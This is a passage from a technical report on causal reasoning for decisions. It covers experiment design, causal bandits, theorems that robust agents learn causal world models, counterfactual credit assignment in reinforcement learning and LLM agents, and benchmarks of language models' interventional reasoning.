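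Suppose the doctor thinks the two clinics are equally likely. At the drug's actual cost of 5, prescribing has an expected utility of 55.5 and withholding has 62.5, so she withholds. If she knew which clinic she was in, her expected utility would average 65. Knowing the graph is therefore worth 2.5 units per patient. She should switch to prescribing only if the probability of the severity-first clinic rises above about 0.79, the threshold from the first section.

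She could withhold the drug from the next few patients, whatever doctors would normally have done, and measure their severity a week later. Each patient will be severe with probability 0.5 in the severity-first clinic and 0.2 in the drug-first clinic. If the first patient is severe, the probability that the clinic is severity-first rises to $0.5/0.7$, or 0.71, which isn't enough to change her decision. If the first two are both severe, it rises to 0.86.

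| Patients measured | Severe cases needed to change the decision | Gain per later patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No result would change it | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5 or more | 1.25 |
| Certainty about the graph | | 2.5 |

Giving these patients the drug would be just as informative about the graph, but it would reduce expected utility by 7 units per patient. Withholding it doesn't reduce expected utility, since she would have withheld it anyway. An experimenter who cared only about the graph would have no reason to prefer either design.

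Severity is also a better outcome to measure here than recovery, the outcome she cares about. An untreated patient who fails to recover is only 1.5 times as likely in the severity-first clinic as in the other, so she would need at least four patients for recovery data alone to change her decision. Once she has measured severity, recovery adds nothing, because the two clinics have the same recovery rates for each combination of severity and treatment.

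When an act can take many levels, as when choosing the dose of a drug, nobody can try them all. Bayesian optimisation puts a probability distribution over the curve that relates dose to average outcome, and uses that distribution to choose the next dose to try. Causal Bayesian optimisation adds a causal graph, which helps to choose which variables to set. Where an effect is identifiable, observational data can provide a first estimate of the curve.

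### The cheapest experiment for one effect

Sometimes the clinic can't randomise the drug itself. In *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification*, Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash (2022) look for the cheapest set of variables to intervene on that would make one chosen effect identifiable. They assume that the analyst knows the graph, including where hidden confounders act.

In an earlier example, income and an inherited condition both affected whether a patient had a check-up. Income also affected who got a drug, and the condition affected recovery. Suppose that doctors also prescribe the drug more readily to patients who have had the check-up, that the check-up affects recovery only through the drug, and that nobody recorded income or the condition. The path drug ← check-up ← condition → recovery is open unless the analyst adjusts for the check-up, but adjusting opens the path drug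 ← income → check-up ← condition → recovery. The drug's effect is not identifiable from the records.

The clinic could assign check-ups by lottery instead. Neither income nor the condition would then affect who gets a check-up, so both paths would be closed. The recovery rate among patients who took the drug would then equal the rate under $do(\text{drug})$, even though the drug itself was not randomised.

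This graph has one hedge, the structure that prevents an effect from being identified. It contains the check-up, the drug and recovery, and setting either the check-up or the drug breaks it. With several hedges, the analyst needs the cheapest set of variables that includes at least one from each hedge and none from the group whose distribution she is trying to compute. Akbari and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete even if all the variables cost the same, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They give an algorithm that can find the best set, and faster approximate algorithms that came close to it on random graphs. They also note that experiments designed to identify every effect in a graph may cost more than experiments for a single effect.

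### Which variables should an agent leave alone?

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among acts with unknown average rewards, so every trial is both a decision and an experiment. In the causal bandits that Lattimore and colleagues studied in 2016, the acts are interventions in a causal graph, and the agent sees other variables as well as the reward.

The graph lets an agent learn about several acts from one trial. Suppose ten yes-or-no factors affect the reward and have no causes in common, with each value occurring half of the time. There are 20 ways to set a single factor, so an agent that divides 1,000 trials equally among them gets 50 trials of each. If it only watches, it gets about 500 trials that are informative about each setting, because without confounding, observing a value and setting it give the same average reward. But a value that occurs 1% of the time would appear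 in only about ten trials, so the agent should save its interventions for rare values.

With confounding, intervening can lower the reward. Suppose a hidden bit $U$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Nature sets $X$ to the opposite of $U$, and the agent receives 1 if $X$ and $U$ differ and 0 otherwise. If the agent leaves $X$ alone, it always receives 1. If it forces $X$ to be 0 or 1, it receives 1 only half of the time:

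$$E[Y]=1,\qquad E[Y\mid do(X=0)]=E[Y\mid do(X=1)]=\tfrac12$$

An agent that always sets every variable it controls will never discover that leaving one alone can be better. In the severity-first clinic, for example, letting the doctors prescribe as usual yields 60.5 units on average, compared with 60 for treating everyone and 55 for treating nobody.

Lee and Bareinboim showed in 2018 how to use a causal graph to find the sets of variables that could be worth setting. In the graph $Z\to X\to Y$, for example, suppose that a hidden variable affects both $X$ and the reward $Y$, and that $X$ and $Z$ each have two values. The agent has nine options: it can set neither variable, $Z$ alone in two ways, $X$ alone in two ways, or both in four ways. Setting both is the same as setting $X$ alone, because $Z$ affects the reward only through $X$. Setting neither yields an average of what the two settings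 of $Z$ would yield, so the better of those settings is at least as good. The agent therefore has to try only the four options that set $Z$ alone or $X$ alone.

### Inclinations as evidence

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl pointed out in 2015 that an agent can do better than either randomising or following its usual choice if hidden variables affect what it is inclined to do. The agent first notes its inclination, then chooses the act with the best results among occasions with the same inclination. With $T^*$ for the inclination, as in Dawid's theory, it maximises

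$$E[U\mid do(a),\,T^*=t]$$

In the severity-first clinic, a newcomer who can't see severity could ask one of the original doctors what they would prescribe:

| | Utility with the drug | Utility without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor would treat | 51 | 40 |
| The doctor would not treat | 69 | 70 |

In an ordinary randomised trial that did not account for the doctor's opinion, giving everyone the drug would look best. The table shows that following the doctor's opinion is worth 0.5 units more per patient.

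An inclination can also be a reason to do the opposite. In a variant of the hidden-bit game, the agent is always inclined to set $X$ equal to $U$. Following its inclination always yields 0, randomising yields one half on average, and going against its inclination always yields 1. In a standard trial, both acts would average one half, which would wrongly suggest that the choice makes no difference. To discover the pattern, the experimenter must record the inclination before randomising the act.

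In this reasoning, the evidence is the agent's inclination, which it observes before acting, and the act itself is still an intervention. This avoids the self-delusion described earlier, in which a program mistakes its own act for evidence.

### Do good decisions require a causal model?

A clinic that has run a randomised trial can choose well without knowing the graph. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a harder task, in which an agent must go on choosing well after somebody intervenes on its environment. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

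- The agent's decision affects its utility directly, but not through any other variable. Predicting and betting usually fit this description, while treating a patient does not.
- No single decision is best in every state of the environment.
- The model of the environment includes all common causes of its variables, though the agent need not observe them all.
- The agent chooses optimally after every "local intervention" and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, for example by fixing its value or swapping yes and no.

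The agent may know which intervention has taken place. The theorem states that someone who knows the utility function and the agent's policy after each intervention can work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables upstream of the utility. This holds for almost all probabilities and utilities.

The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent bets on whether the ground is wet or dry, and wins 1 if it is right. If somebody forces the sprinkler off, the ground is dry with probability 0.8, so the agent bets on dry. If somebody soaks the ground, the agent bets on wet. Now suppose somebody forces the sprinkler off with probability $q$ and soaks the ground otherwise. The probability of dry ground is then $0.8q$, and the agent should switch bets when this equals one half, at $q=0.625$. An observer who didn't know the 0.8 could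 find the switching point by trial and error, and then calculate $0.5/0.625=0.8$.

In general, let $\Delta_1$ be the difference in expected utility between the two decisions under one intervention, and $\Delta_2$ the same difference under the other. The switching point is

$$q=\frac{1}{1-\Delta_1/\Delta_2}$$

In the garden, $\Delta_1=0.8-0.2=0.6$ and $\Delta_2=-1$. The observer can repeat the procedure with the sprinkler forced on. If the probability of dry ground changes, the sprinkler affects the ground. The observer can then work backwards from the utility to upstream variables, such as the season.

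Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. If the agent's expected utility is always within $\delta$ of the best possible, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and the observer may miss weak arrows. Conversely, they prove that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret after any such intervention. They tested the recovery method on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables.

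An agent trained only on records of two associated variables cannot tell which affects the other, because the causal graphs for the two directions are Markov equivalent. Without further data or assumptions, no training method can guarantee good decisions after every intervention.

### How strong are the assumptions?

Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to agents that can handle interventions on every variable that affects their utility, which is far more than most decisions require. They expect that an agent robust to fewer changes must still have learned part of the causal graph. But good performance in ordinary conditions doesn't show that an agent has a causal model.

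One could also object that the theorem assumes much of its conclusion, because choosing well after arbitrary interventions is the ability that causal models provide. The objection has some merit, but the result is not trivial, because an observer who sees only the agent's final decisions can recover relations among variables that neither the observer nor the agent observes directly.

The theorem concerns the information in a policy, and an agent need not store that information as a graph. A table listing the best bet for every possible intervention would satisfy the theorem. The phrase "almost all" excludes special cases. For example, if one variable affects only the variance of another, and expected utility depends only on the second variable's mean, the agent's choices will not reveal the connection.

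The assumption that decisions have no effect on the environment does not hold in the clinic or in most reinforcement learning. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) drop this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They prove that robust agents must have learned the causal model even if their actions change their environment, and give an algorithm for extracting causal knowledge from such agents.

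### Agents that can pursue many goals

In a related theorem, the goal changes instead of the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in an MDP without a fixed reward. The environment has finitely many states, at least two acts and constant transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't randomise. For any goal made up of at most $n$ steps, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible.

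The agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. In the earlier example of a chronic illness, a patient who takes the drug is stable the next month with probability 0.8. Suppose the agent must give the drug to stable patients 100 times and commit in advance to one of two results: at most $k$ of them are stable a month later, or more than $k$ are. A competent agent will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is 70 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 90. It will switch near 80, which reveals the probability of 0.8.

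For $P=0.8$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.06. With a failure rate of $\delta=0.9$, this bound rises to 0.18, but it falls to 0.018 if the agent can manage goals of 10,001 steps at that failure rate. So even an agent that usually fails must carry accurate information about its environment if it can meet this standard for very long goals.

The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out even rough transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal for those goals alone. In the clinic example, a doctor who always makes the right choice for the next patient reveals which act is better, but not the recovery rate under either act.

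They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five acts. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Later papers relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise, if $\delta$ is below one half. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows randomisation and requires only a low average regret over the test goals. An agent's choices still reveal what it has learned when it randomises. For example, if one bet would succeed with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, an agent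 whose success rate is at least 95% of the best possible can choose the worse bet at most 5.6% of the time.

The recovered model contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. Suppose one of two state variables affects the other at the same moment. Transition probabilities generally don't show which variable affects the other, but an agent doesn't need to know this to plan. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. Nayebi adds that the transition probabilities describe interventions only if the agent's choice of an act amounts to $do(a)$, which is a separate assumption. Even then, the probabilities generally don't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

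Hidden states weaken the conclusion further, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given length. Nayebi shows that good performance then no longer reveals the true transition probabilities. Good performance does require a memory that separates histories when they lead to clearly different predictions, but only if the agent's goals depend on those predictions.

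## What do counterfactuals add to learning from past decisions?

A learner that receives a reward after a long series of acts faces the credit assignment problem, which *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) defines as "determining the contributions of actions towards outcomes". Suppose a patient at the clinic takes the drug in January, goes without it in February, takes it in March and then recovers. A simple learning algorithm credits all three decisions with the recovery because they all came before it. Over many patients, the credit for irrelevant decisions averages out, but this can take a huge amount of data.

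A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as whether a patient who took a drug in March and recovered would have recovered without it. If so, we should not credit the prescription for the recovery. The answer depends on facts about the patient that nobody recorded, but what happened in March is evidence about those facts.

### Replaying a case with a different act

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, answer such questions by rewriting a POMDP as a structural causal model:

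$$s_{t+1}=f_S(s_t,a_t,u_t),\qquad o_t=f_O(s_t,v_t),\qquad a_t=f_\pi(h_t,w_t)$$

The noise variables $u_t$, $v_t$ and $w_t$ contain all the randomness, and no act affects them. One can write any POMDP this way. For example, if a patient recovers with probability 0.65, $u_t$ can be a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and she recovers whenever it is below 0.65. Changing the policy replaces only $f_\pi$.

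A counterfactual calculation then has three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what happened.
2. Change the act.
3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred noise.

We can do the same calculation in canonical form, with the patient's type in place of the noise. In population A from the section on canonical form, the drug never prevents a recovery. If we learn that a severe patient recovered with the drug, the probability that she would have recovered without it rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

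Buesing and colleagues prove that averaging the counterfactual answers over all the records gives the ordinary interventional distribution if the model is correct. In population A, half of the treated severe patients recover, and 60% of those who recover would have recovered untreated. None of the other half would have. The average is $0.5\times 0.6+0.5\times 0=0.3$, which is the recovery rate without the drug.

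### Learning from replayed episodes

The averages agree when the model is correct, but a model can be right about how acts work and wrong about the circumstances in which people act. Recorded cases can then give a better estimate than simulated ones. Suppose the clinic's analyst knows every recovery rate but believes that only 20% of patients are severe, when half are. If she simulates "treat everyone" on new patients, she gets a recovery rate of 0.74, when the true rate is 0.65. If she instead infers each recorded patient's severity from the test result, she gets 0.71, because 55% of the real patients tested positive, which partly corrects her belief. If the records reveal severity exactly, she gets 0.65.

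Buesing and colleagues built a learning algorithm, counterfactually guided policy search, on this idea. It logs episodes in the real environment, infers the circumstances of each one and simulates what other acts would have led to in them. It then adjusts the policy towards the acts that did well.

The test used a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent has 50 steps to push three boxes onto three targets in a 10-by-10 grid. The agent can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. It sees its immediate surroundings, but every other tile looks empty 90% of the time. The starting layout is the unknown circumstance. Every real layout was solvable, but a neural network trained to generate layouts often produced impossible ones, so its estimates of a policy's value were badly wrong. The error shrank as the network was given more of a logged episode, and layouts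 inferred from whole episodes gave accurate estimates. Importance sampling had relative errors above 0.8 because the logged policy had moved at random.

The algorithm also learned better policies than a standard learner with no model, and better ones than the same method using invented layouts or layouts inferred from the first observation alone. But the researchers had given it the true rules of the game, which the standard learner didn't have, and had used the true layouts to train the network that inferred layouts. Buesing and colleagues warn that if the inference is poor, the algorithm could attribute the effects of bad luck to the agent's actions and overestimate the alternatives.

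Sokoban also avoids a more basic problem because its moves are deterministic. Once the layout is known, each alternative act could have had only one outcome.

### Models that agree about every experiment

Let $U$ be a fair coin toss with value 0 or 1. In one model, $Y=U$. In another, $Y=X \text{ xor } U$, which is 1 exactly when $X$ and $U$ differ. In both models, $Y$ equals 1 half the time whether we set $X$ to 0 or 1, so no experiment can distinguish them. If we observe $X=0$ and $Y=1$, both models imply that $U=1$. If $X$ had been 1, $Y$ would have been 1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

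Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the act taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One way to model how an outcome occurs is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into a piece for each outcome and let a random number select one. Suppose outcome 2 occurred. The alternative would have produced outcome 3 if the pieces are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 if they are in the order 1, 2, 4, 3.

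Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with an assumption called counterfactual stability. If outcome $i$ occurred, a different act could have led to outcome $j$ only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j}>\frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities under the act taken and the alternative. Here the ratio is 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so only outcome 4 could have replaced outcome 2. With two acts and two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity: an act that raises the recovery rate never prevents a recovery. For the clinic's severe patients, this selects population A.

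Their Gumbel-max model satisfies stability for any number of outcomes. It gives each outcome an independent random score $g_j$ from a standard Gumbel distribution, and the outcome is

$$\arg\max_j\,\{\log p_j+g_j\}$$

To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst samples scores that make the observed outcome win, then checks which outcome wins with $p'$ in place of $p$. Oberst and Sontag stress that no data can show that this model is the right one.

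Oberst and Sontag used counterfactual replay to look for flaws in a treatment policy for simulated sepsis patients. The simulated doctors followed a nearly optimal policy and knew each patient's glucose level and diabetes status. Oberst and Sontag removed both variables from 1,000 patient records, estimated an MDP from the remaining data and computed its best policy. Weighted importance sampling, ordinary simulation and counterfactual replay all rated this policy above the doctors', but it did much worse in the simulator because the MDP omitted confounders, an error that replay can't correct.

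The individual replays were more useful. About 10% of the patients had died, but the model predicted that they would probably have survived under the new policy. In one such case, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and every replay ended in a quick discharge. The model had no information about glucose, and it had learned that patients whose other three vital signs are normal usually go home when treatment stops. A doctor reading the full chart could spot this mistake, which did not show up in the average.

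An analyst who doesn't want to commit to one model can calculate the range of answers across all the candidate models. The probability that a treated severe patient who recovered would have recovered without treatment is between 0 and 0.6, with populations B and A at the two ends.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti derive such bounds for MDPs in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025). An existing method optimises over every function from states and acts to next states, and with ten states and two acts there are $10^{20}$ such functions. Lally and colleagues replace this optimisation with explicit formulas, which made their method 4 to 251 times faster than the Gumbel-max calculation in their tests.

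Without further assumptions, the bounds are often too wide to be useful. In one small example, a process moved from state 0 to state 1, and we ask where it would have gone had it started in a different state. From that other state it normally goes to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6, but the counterfactual probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 and 0.65. Lally and colleagues object that the process could have reached state 2 from its actual starting state but didn't, so state 2 shouldn't become more likely in hindsight. The same reasoning applies to state 0. If neither probability can rise, both must keep their normal values, because they sum to 1.

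With these assumptions and stability, they compute policies that maximise the worst-case counterfactual reward, and report that these are more robust than Gumbel-max policies when the causal model is uncertain. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. It seeks policies that guarantee a chosen return while changing as few of the original acts as possible.

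### Assigning credit without modelling the noise

Other methods use hindsight without a structural model. They improve on policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_t)\,(G_t-b_t)\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent knows at time $t$, $G_t$ is the return from then on, and $b_t$ is a baseline, usually the average return given $x_t$. An act becomes more likely when its return exceeds the baseline. The direction of these updates is right on average, but luck makes individual estimates noisy.

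*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly but wins because a teammate she has just met turns out to be excellent. An ordinary algorithm would reinforce Alice's mistakes. If the baseline took the teammate's skill into account, the win would be expected and Alice would get little credit for it.

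They prove that a baseline may use any future information $\Phi_t$ that is independent of the act, given $x_t$. The expected direction stays the same, and the variance of $G_t-b_t$ does not increase. Suppose the clinic tosses a coin to choose each treatment and learns afterwards how severe the illness was at the start. Including severity in the baseline reduces this variance by 17%, from 2,381 to 1,981.

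If the act influences $\Phi_t$, the baseline can include the act's own effect and subtract it from the credit. Suppose a coin again decides who gets the drug in the drug-first clinic, where the drug makes patients severely ill. With an ordinary baseline of 60.5, prescribing gets an average credit of $51-60.5=-9.5$, which is correct. If the baseline instead depends on severity, it is 42 for severe patients and 79 for mild ones, so its average among treated patients is $0.8\times 42+0.2\times 79=49.4$. Prescribing then gets an average credit of $51-49.4=+1.6$ and withholding gets $-1.6$, so the algorithm learns to prescribe a harmful drug. This is the earlier mistake of adjusting for an effect of the act. Multiplying the baseline by $\pi(a\mid x)/P(a\mid x,\Phi)$ restores the correct credit, but these weights can add variance.

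Mesnard and colleagues therefore train one network to summarise each episode in a way that predicts the return, and penalise it if a second network can use the summary to predict the act. In one test, the agent must pick up a key, collect apples in another room and then open a door for a reward of 1. The apples are worth either 1 or 10 each, at random, so the total reward from apples varies by much more than the door is worth. An ordinary algorithm needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, and the new method learned the task much faster. In a simpler task with very little noise, the new method did somewhat worse than the ordinary algorithm because its summaries still carried some information about the act. Weakening the penalty made the new method's performance much worse.

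Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how likely each act is, given that outcome. Let $h(a\mid x,y)$ be the probability that the agent took act $a$ in state $x$, given that it later reached state $y$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{h(a\mid x,y)}{\pi(a\mid x)}=\frac{P(y\mid x,a)}{P(y\mid x)}$$

The ratio is 1 if the act made no difference to reaching $y$. Weighting each later reward by this ratio gives the value of every act, including acts the agent didn't take in that episode. In the severity-first clinic with coin tosses, 60% of patients recover, and 54.2% of those took the drug. The ratio is 1.083, and $0.6\times 1.083=0.65$, the correct recovery rate with the drug. The agent uses $h$ only to assign credit, so it avoids the error of programs that choose acts by conditioning on a high return. But the method requires the agent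 to have chosen the acts itself. On the original doctors' records, the same calculation gives 0.56 instead of 0.65.

The method learned faster than standard policy gradients in three small tasks designed to make credit hard to assign, but it depends on a good estimate of $h$. Mesnard and colleagues found that it struggled in the key task even when the apples had a fixed value, a version that an ordinary algorithm handled perfectly. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) cites another approach to long delays between action and reward, the "counterfactual contribution analysis" that Meulemans and colleagues proposed in 2023.

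### Training language-model agents

A language-model agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task and get a single reward at the end. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, runs each task several times and gives every step in a run the same credit, based on how that run's reward compares with the average across those runs.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds credit for individual steps. The method puts the successful final state into the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each step it took. Steps that score above the average for their run get extra credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 66.1% under GRPO to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on household tasks in ALFWorld.

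This score is only loosely related to the hindsight ratio. The correct denominator is the step's probability when the model isn't given the outcome, but Tan and colleagues use the average hindsight score across the run. Suppose the model would take a routine step with probability 0.9 whether or not it was given the outcome. The correct ratio is 1, but if the average score is 0.45, the step gets a ratio of 2 before any cap. The higher success rates suggest that the score is a useful heuristic, but they aren't evidence that it measures each step's causal contribution. *GraphHCA* (2026) also identifies estimating $h$ as the main practical difficulty with hindsight credit.

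Much of the work on language models that uses the word "counterfactual" compares interventions. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains a "thinker" that advises a "solver". The thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward when the solver works alone. The solo reward doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote, so it meets Mesnard and colleagues' condition for an unbiased baseline. But the solo attempt is a new run with its own random noise, and the method doesn't infer the noise in the original run. *TRACER* (2026) trains an agent to decide how much of each tool's output to keep in memory. A learned model predicts how much the later cost would fall if the agent had kept everything from one tool, and the agent's credit for that tool is the memory saved minus this amount.

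### Does choosing an act require counterfactuals?

Dawid has argued for more than two decades that making decisions doesn't require counterfactuals, because one distribution of outcomes for each act is enough. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) adds that treating both potential outcomes as real makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine the future. Even then, nobody has the information needed to make use of this.

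*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) traces the dispute between Dawid and Pearl to whether adding unobserved variables can meaningfully turn any probabilistic causal model into a deterministic one. Buesing and colleagues' construction shows that this is always mathematically possible, but not that the added variables are real. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) accepts half of Dawid's criticism. The distribution of outcomes under each treatment is testable, but the joint distribution of outcomes under both treatments is not.

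A learner can still use counterfactuals without believing in them. In population B, no treated severe patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug, but 60% of those who didn't recover would have recovered without it. Averaged over all treated severe patients, the recovery rate without the drug is $0.5\times 0+0.5\times 0.6=0.3$, the same as in population A. So replaying all the records gives the same expected utility for each act whichever population is real. Mesnard and colleagues' baselines likewise leave the expected direction of learning unchanged. Counterfactuals can make learning faster or less sensitive to a poor model, and Dawid can accept this without giving up his claim about what a choice requires.

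His objection matters more when someone acts on the answer for a single case. Oberst and Sontag mention medical malpractice, where a patient must show that the injury would not have happened but for the doctor's error. For a severely ill patient who took the drug and did not recover, the probability that she would have recovered without it is zero in population A and 0.6 in population B, and no trial of the drug could determine which probability is right.

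## Do language models distinguish intervening from observing?

A language model that outputs "altitude affects temperature" may only be repeating a fact from its training text. To determine whether the clinic's drug works, it would have to calculate $P(\text{recovery}\mid do(\text{drug}))$ from the graph and the recovery rates in the question. A model that prescribes treatment would also have to act on that probability instead of the raw rates in the records. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

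Questions about familiar causes and effects are enough to test whether a model recalls them. In *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) reproduced an earlier result in which OpenAI's GPT-4 identified the causal relation in 96% of the Tübingen pairs, a public collection of real causes and effects.

A test of calculation should use unfamiliar variables and include questions where conditioning gives the wrong answer. The severity-first and drug-first clinics would make a good pair because they have identical records but opposite best acts. A tester could show a model the same table with each story and give credit only if both answers are correct. Comparing all treated patients with all untreated ones would yield "withhold" for both stories, and always adjusting for severity would yield "prescribe" for both.

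For choices, the evidence has to be what a model does when it must pick an act or an experiment itself.

### The "causal parrots" argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models only recite causal facts found in their training text. They start from the causal hierarchy theorem, under which observational data can't determine causal claims without further causal assumptions, however large the model or dataset. But people write down what they have learned about causes, so text contains causal facts as well as correlations. A scientist could work out from measurements that altitude affects temperature, while a language model can pick up the same fact from an encyclopaedia.

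Zečević and colleagues call the source of text that states causal facts a meta structural causal model, a model whose variables include causal facts about other structural causal models. Training on this text exposes a language model to correlations between causal facts, and the model can repeat what the text states whether or not it is true. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this explains why language models sometimes answer causal questions correctly.

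The theorem does not fully support the conjecture, because it limits only what can be learned about a system from passive data on that system. A question that states the causal graph supplies the missing assumptions, and answering it is then ordinary calculation. The theorem also does not rule out causal learning by an agent that runs its own experiments. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) restates the sceptical view that language models capture $P(Y\mid X)$ when they need $P(Y\mid do(X))$. It favours models that take the agent's act as a separate input, but concedes that these can also learn spurious correlations from passive data. Whether language models can do more than recite is therefore an empirical question.

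### Updating a graph after an intervention

Kasetty and colleagues tested whether language models could do one step of the calculation, deleting the arrows into a variable that somebody sets. They described a graph in sentences such as "b causes c", said that someone had performed a perfect intervention on one variable, and asked whether one variable would still change another. The model also had to answer the same question about the original graph, and scored only if both answers were right.

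To limit recall, the test used three kinds of variable names: random letters, real quantities that included a known cause and effect, and unrelated real quantities in made-up graphs. The table shows accuracy with random letters in cases where the intervention changes the answer, so a model that just repeated the stated arrows would score zero.

| Model | $A\to B$, set $B$ | $B\leftarrow A\to C$, set $C$ | $A\to B\to C$, set $B$ | $A\to B\to C$, set $C$ |
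|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA-3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The GPT models did about as well when an intervention broke a familiar relation. For example, they usually answered correctly that altitude no longer affects temperature once somebody has fixed the temperature. They did worse with made-up relations between real quantities, where GPT-4o's accuracy on the two-variable graph fell from 1.00 to 0.73. Each score comes from only 15 choices of names, so small differences mean little.

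These models are now old, but the results already count against the strongest version of the parrots argument, since no training text describes how a randomly lettered variable responds to an intervention. GPT-4 may have learned from textbooks the rule about deleting arrows, but it had to apply that rule to new cases, which takes more than recitation. The test is still narrow, because its graphs have at most three variables and no probabilities. Models are also told in the prompt that an intervention has taken place, which a decision maker usually has to notice for herself.

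### From correlations to causes

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced Corr2Cause in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* to test whether language models can tell which causal claims follow from a list of correlations. For example, if $A$ and $B$ are each correlated with $C$ but independent of each other, and there are no hidden variables, then $A$ must be a cause of $C$. By contrast, the correlations in the clinic's records do not determine the direction of any arrow. Jin and colleagues generated graphs of two to six variables and counted a claim as valid only if it held in every graph Markov equivalent to the generated one.

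Most of the claims are invalid, so a program that labels every claim invalid is right 84.8% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a model identifies most of the valid claims and rarely labels invalid ones as valid. Random guessing scored 20.4 out of 100, GPT-4 scored 29.1, and the best of the 17 models 33.4.

Models trained further on Corr2Cause questions mostly learned how the questions were worded. The training raised RoBERTa-Large MNLI's score to 94.7, but the score fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues rephrased the claims, and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables with letters from the other end of the alphabet. Another model fell from 94.3 to 32.0 after the renaming.

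Part of the original difficulty seems to have been carrying out a long procedure in one go. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) used a separate prompt for each step of the PC algorithm, a standard method that links every pair of variables, removes the links that the independences rule out, and then directs the remaining links. All five models they tested improved, and the results held when they changed the names and wording. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) applied the benchmark to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, two reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering, and examined the steps that helped them perform better than conventional models.

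### What does a high score on CLadder mean?

CLadder, which several of the same researchers released in 2023, comes closest to testing the calculations in this report. It generates yes-or-no questions of ten types, covering observations, interventions and counterfactuals. Each question describes a causal graph and gives some probabilities. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that such a test measures only how accurately a model calculates, because the question already contains all the information the model needs.

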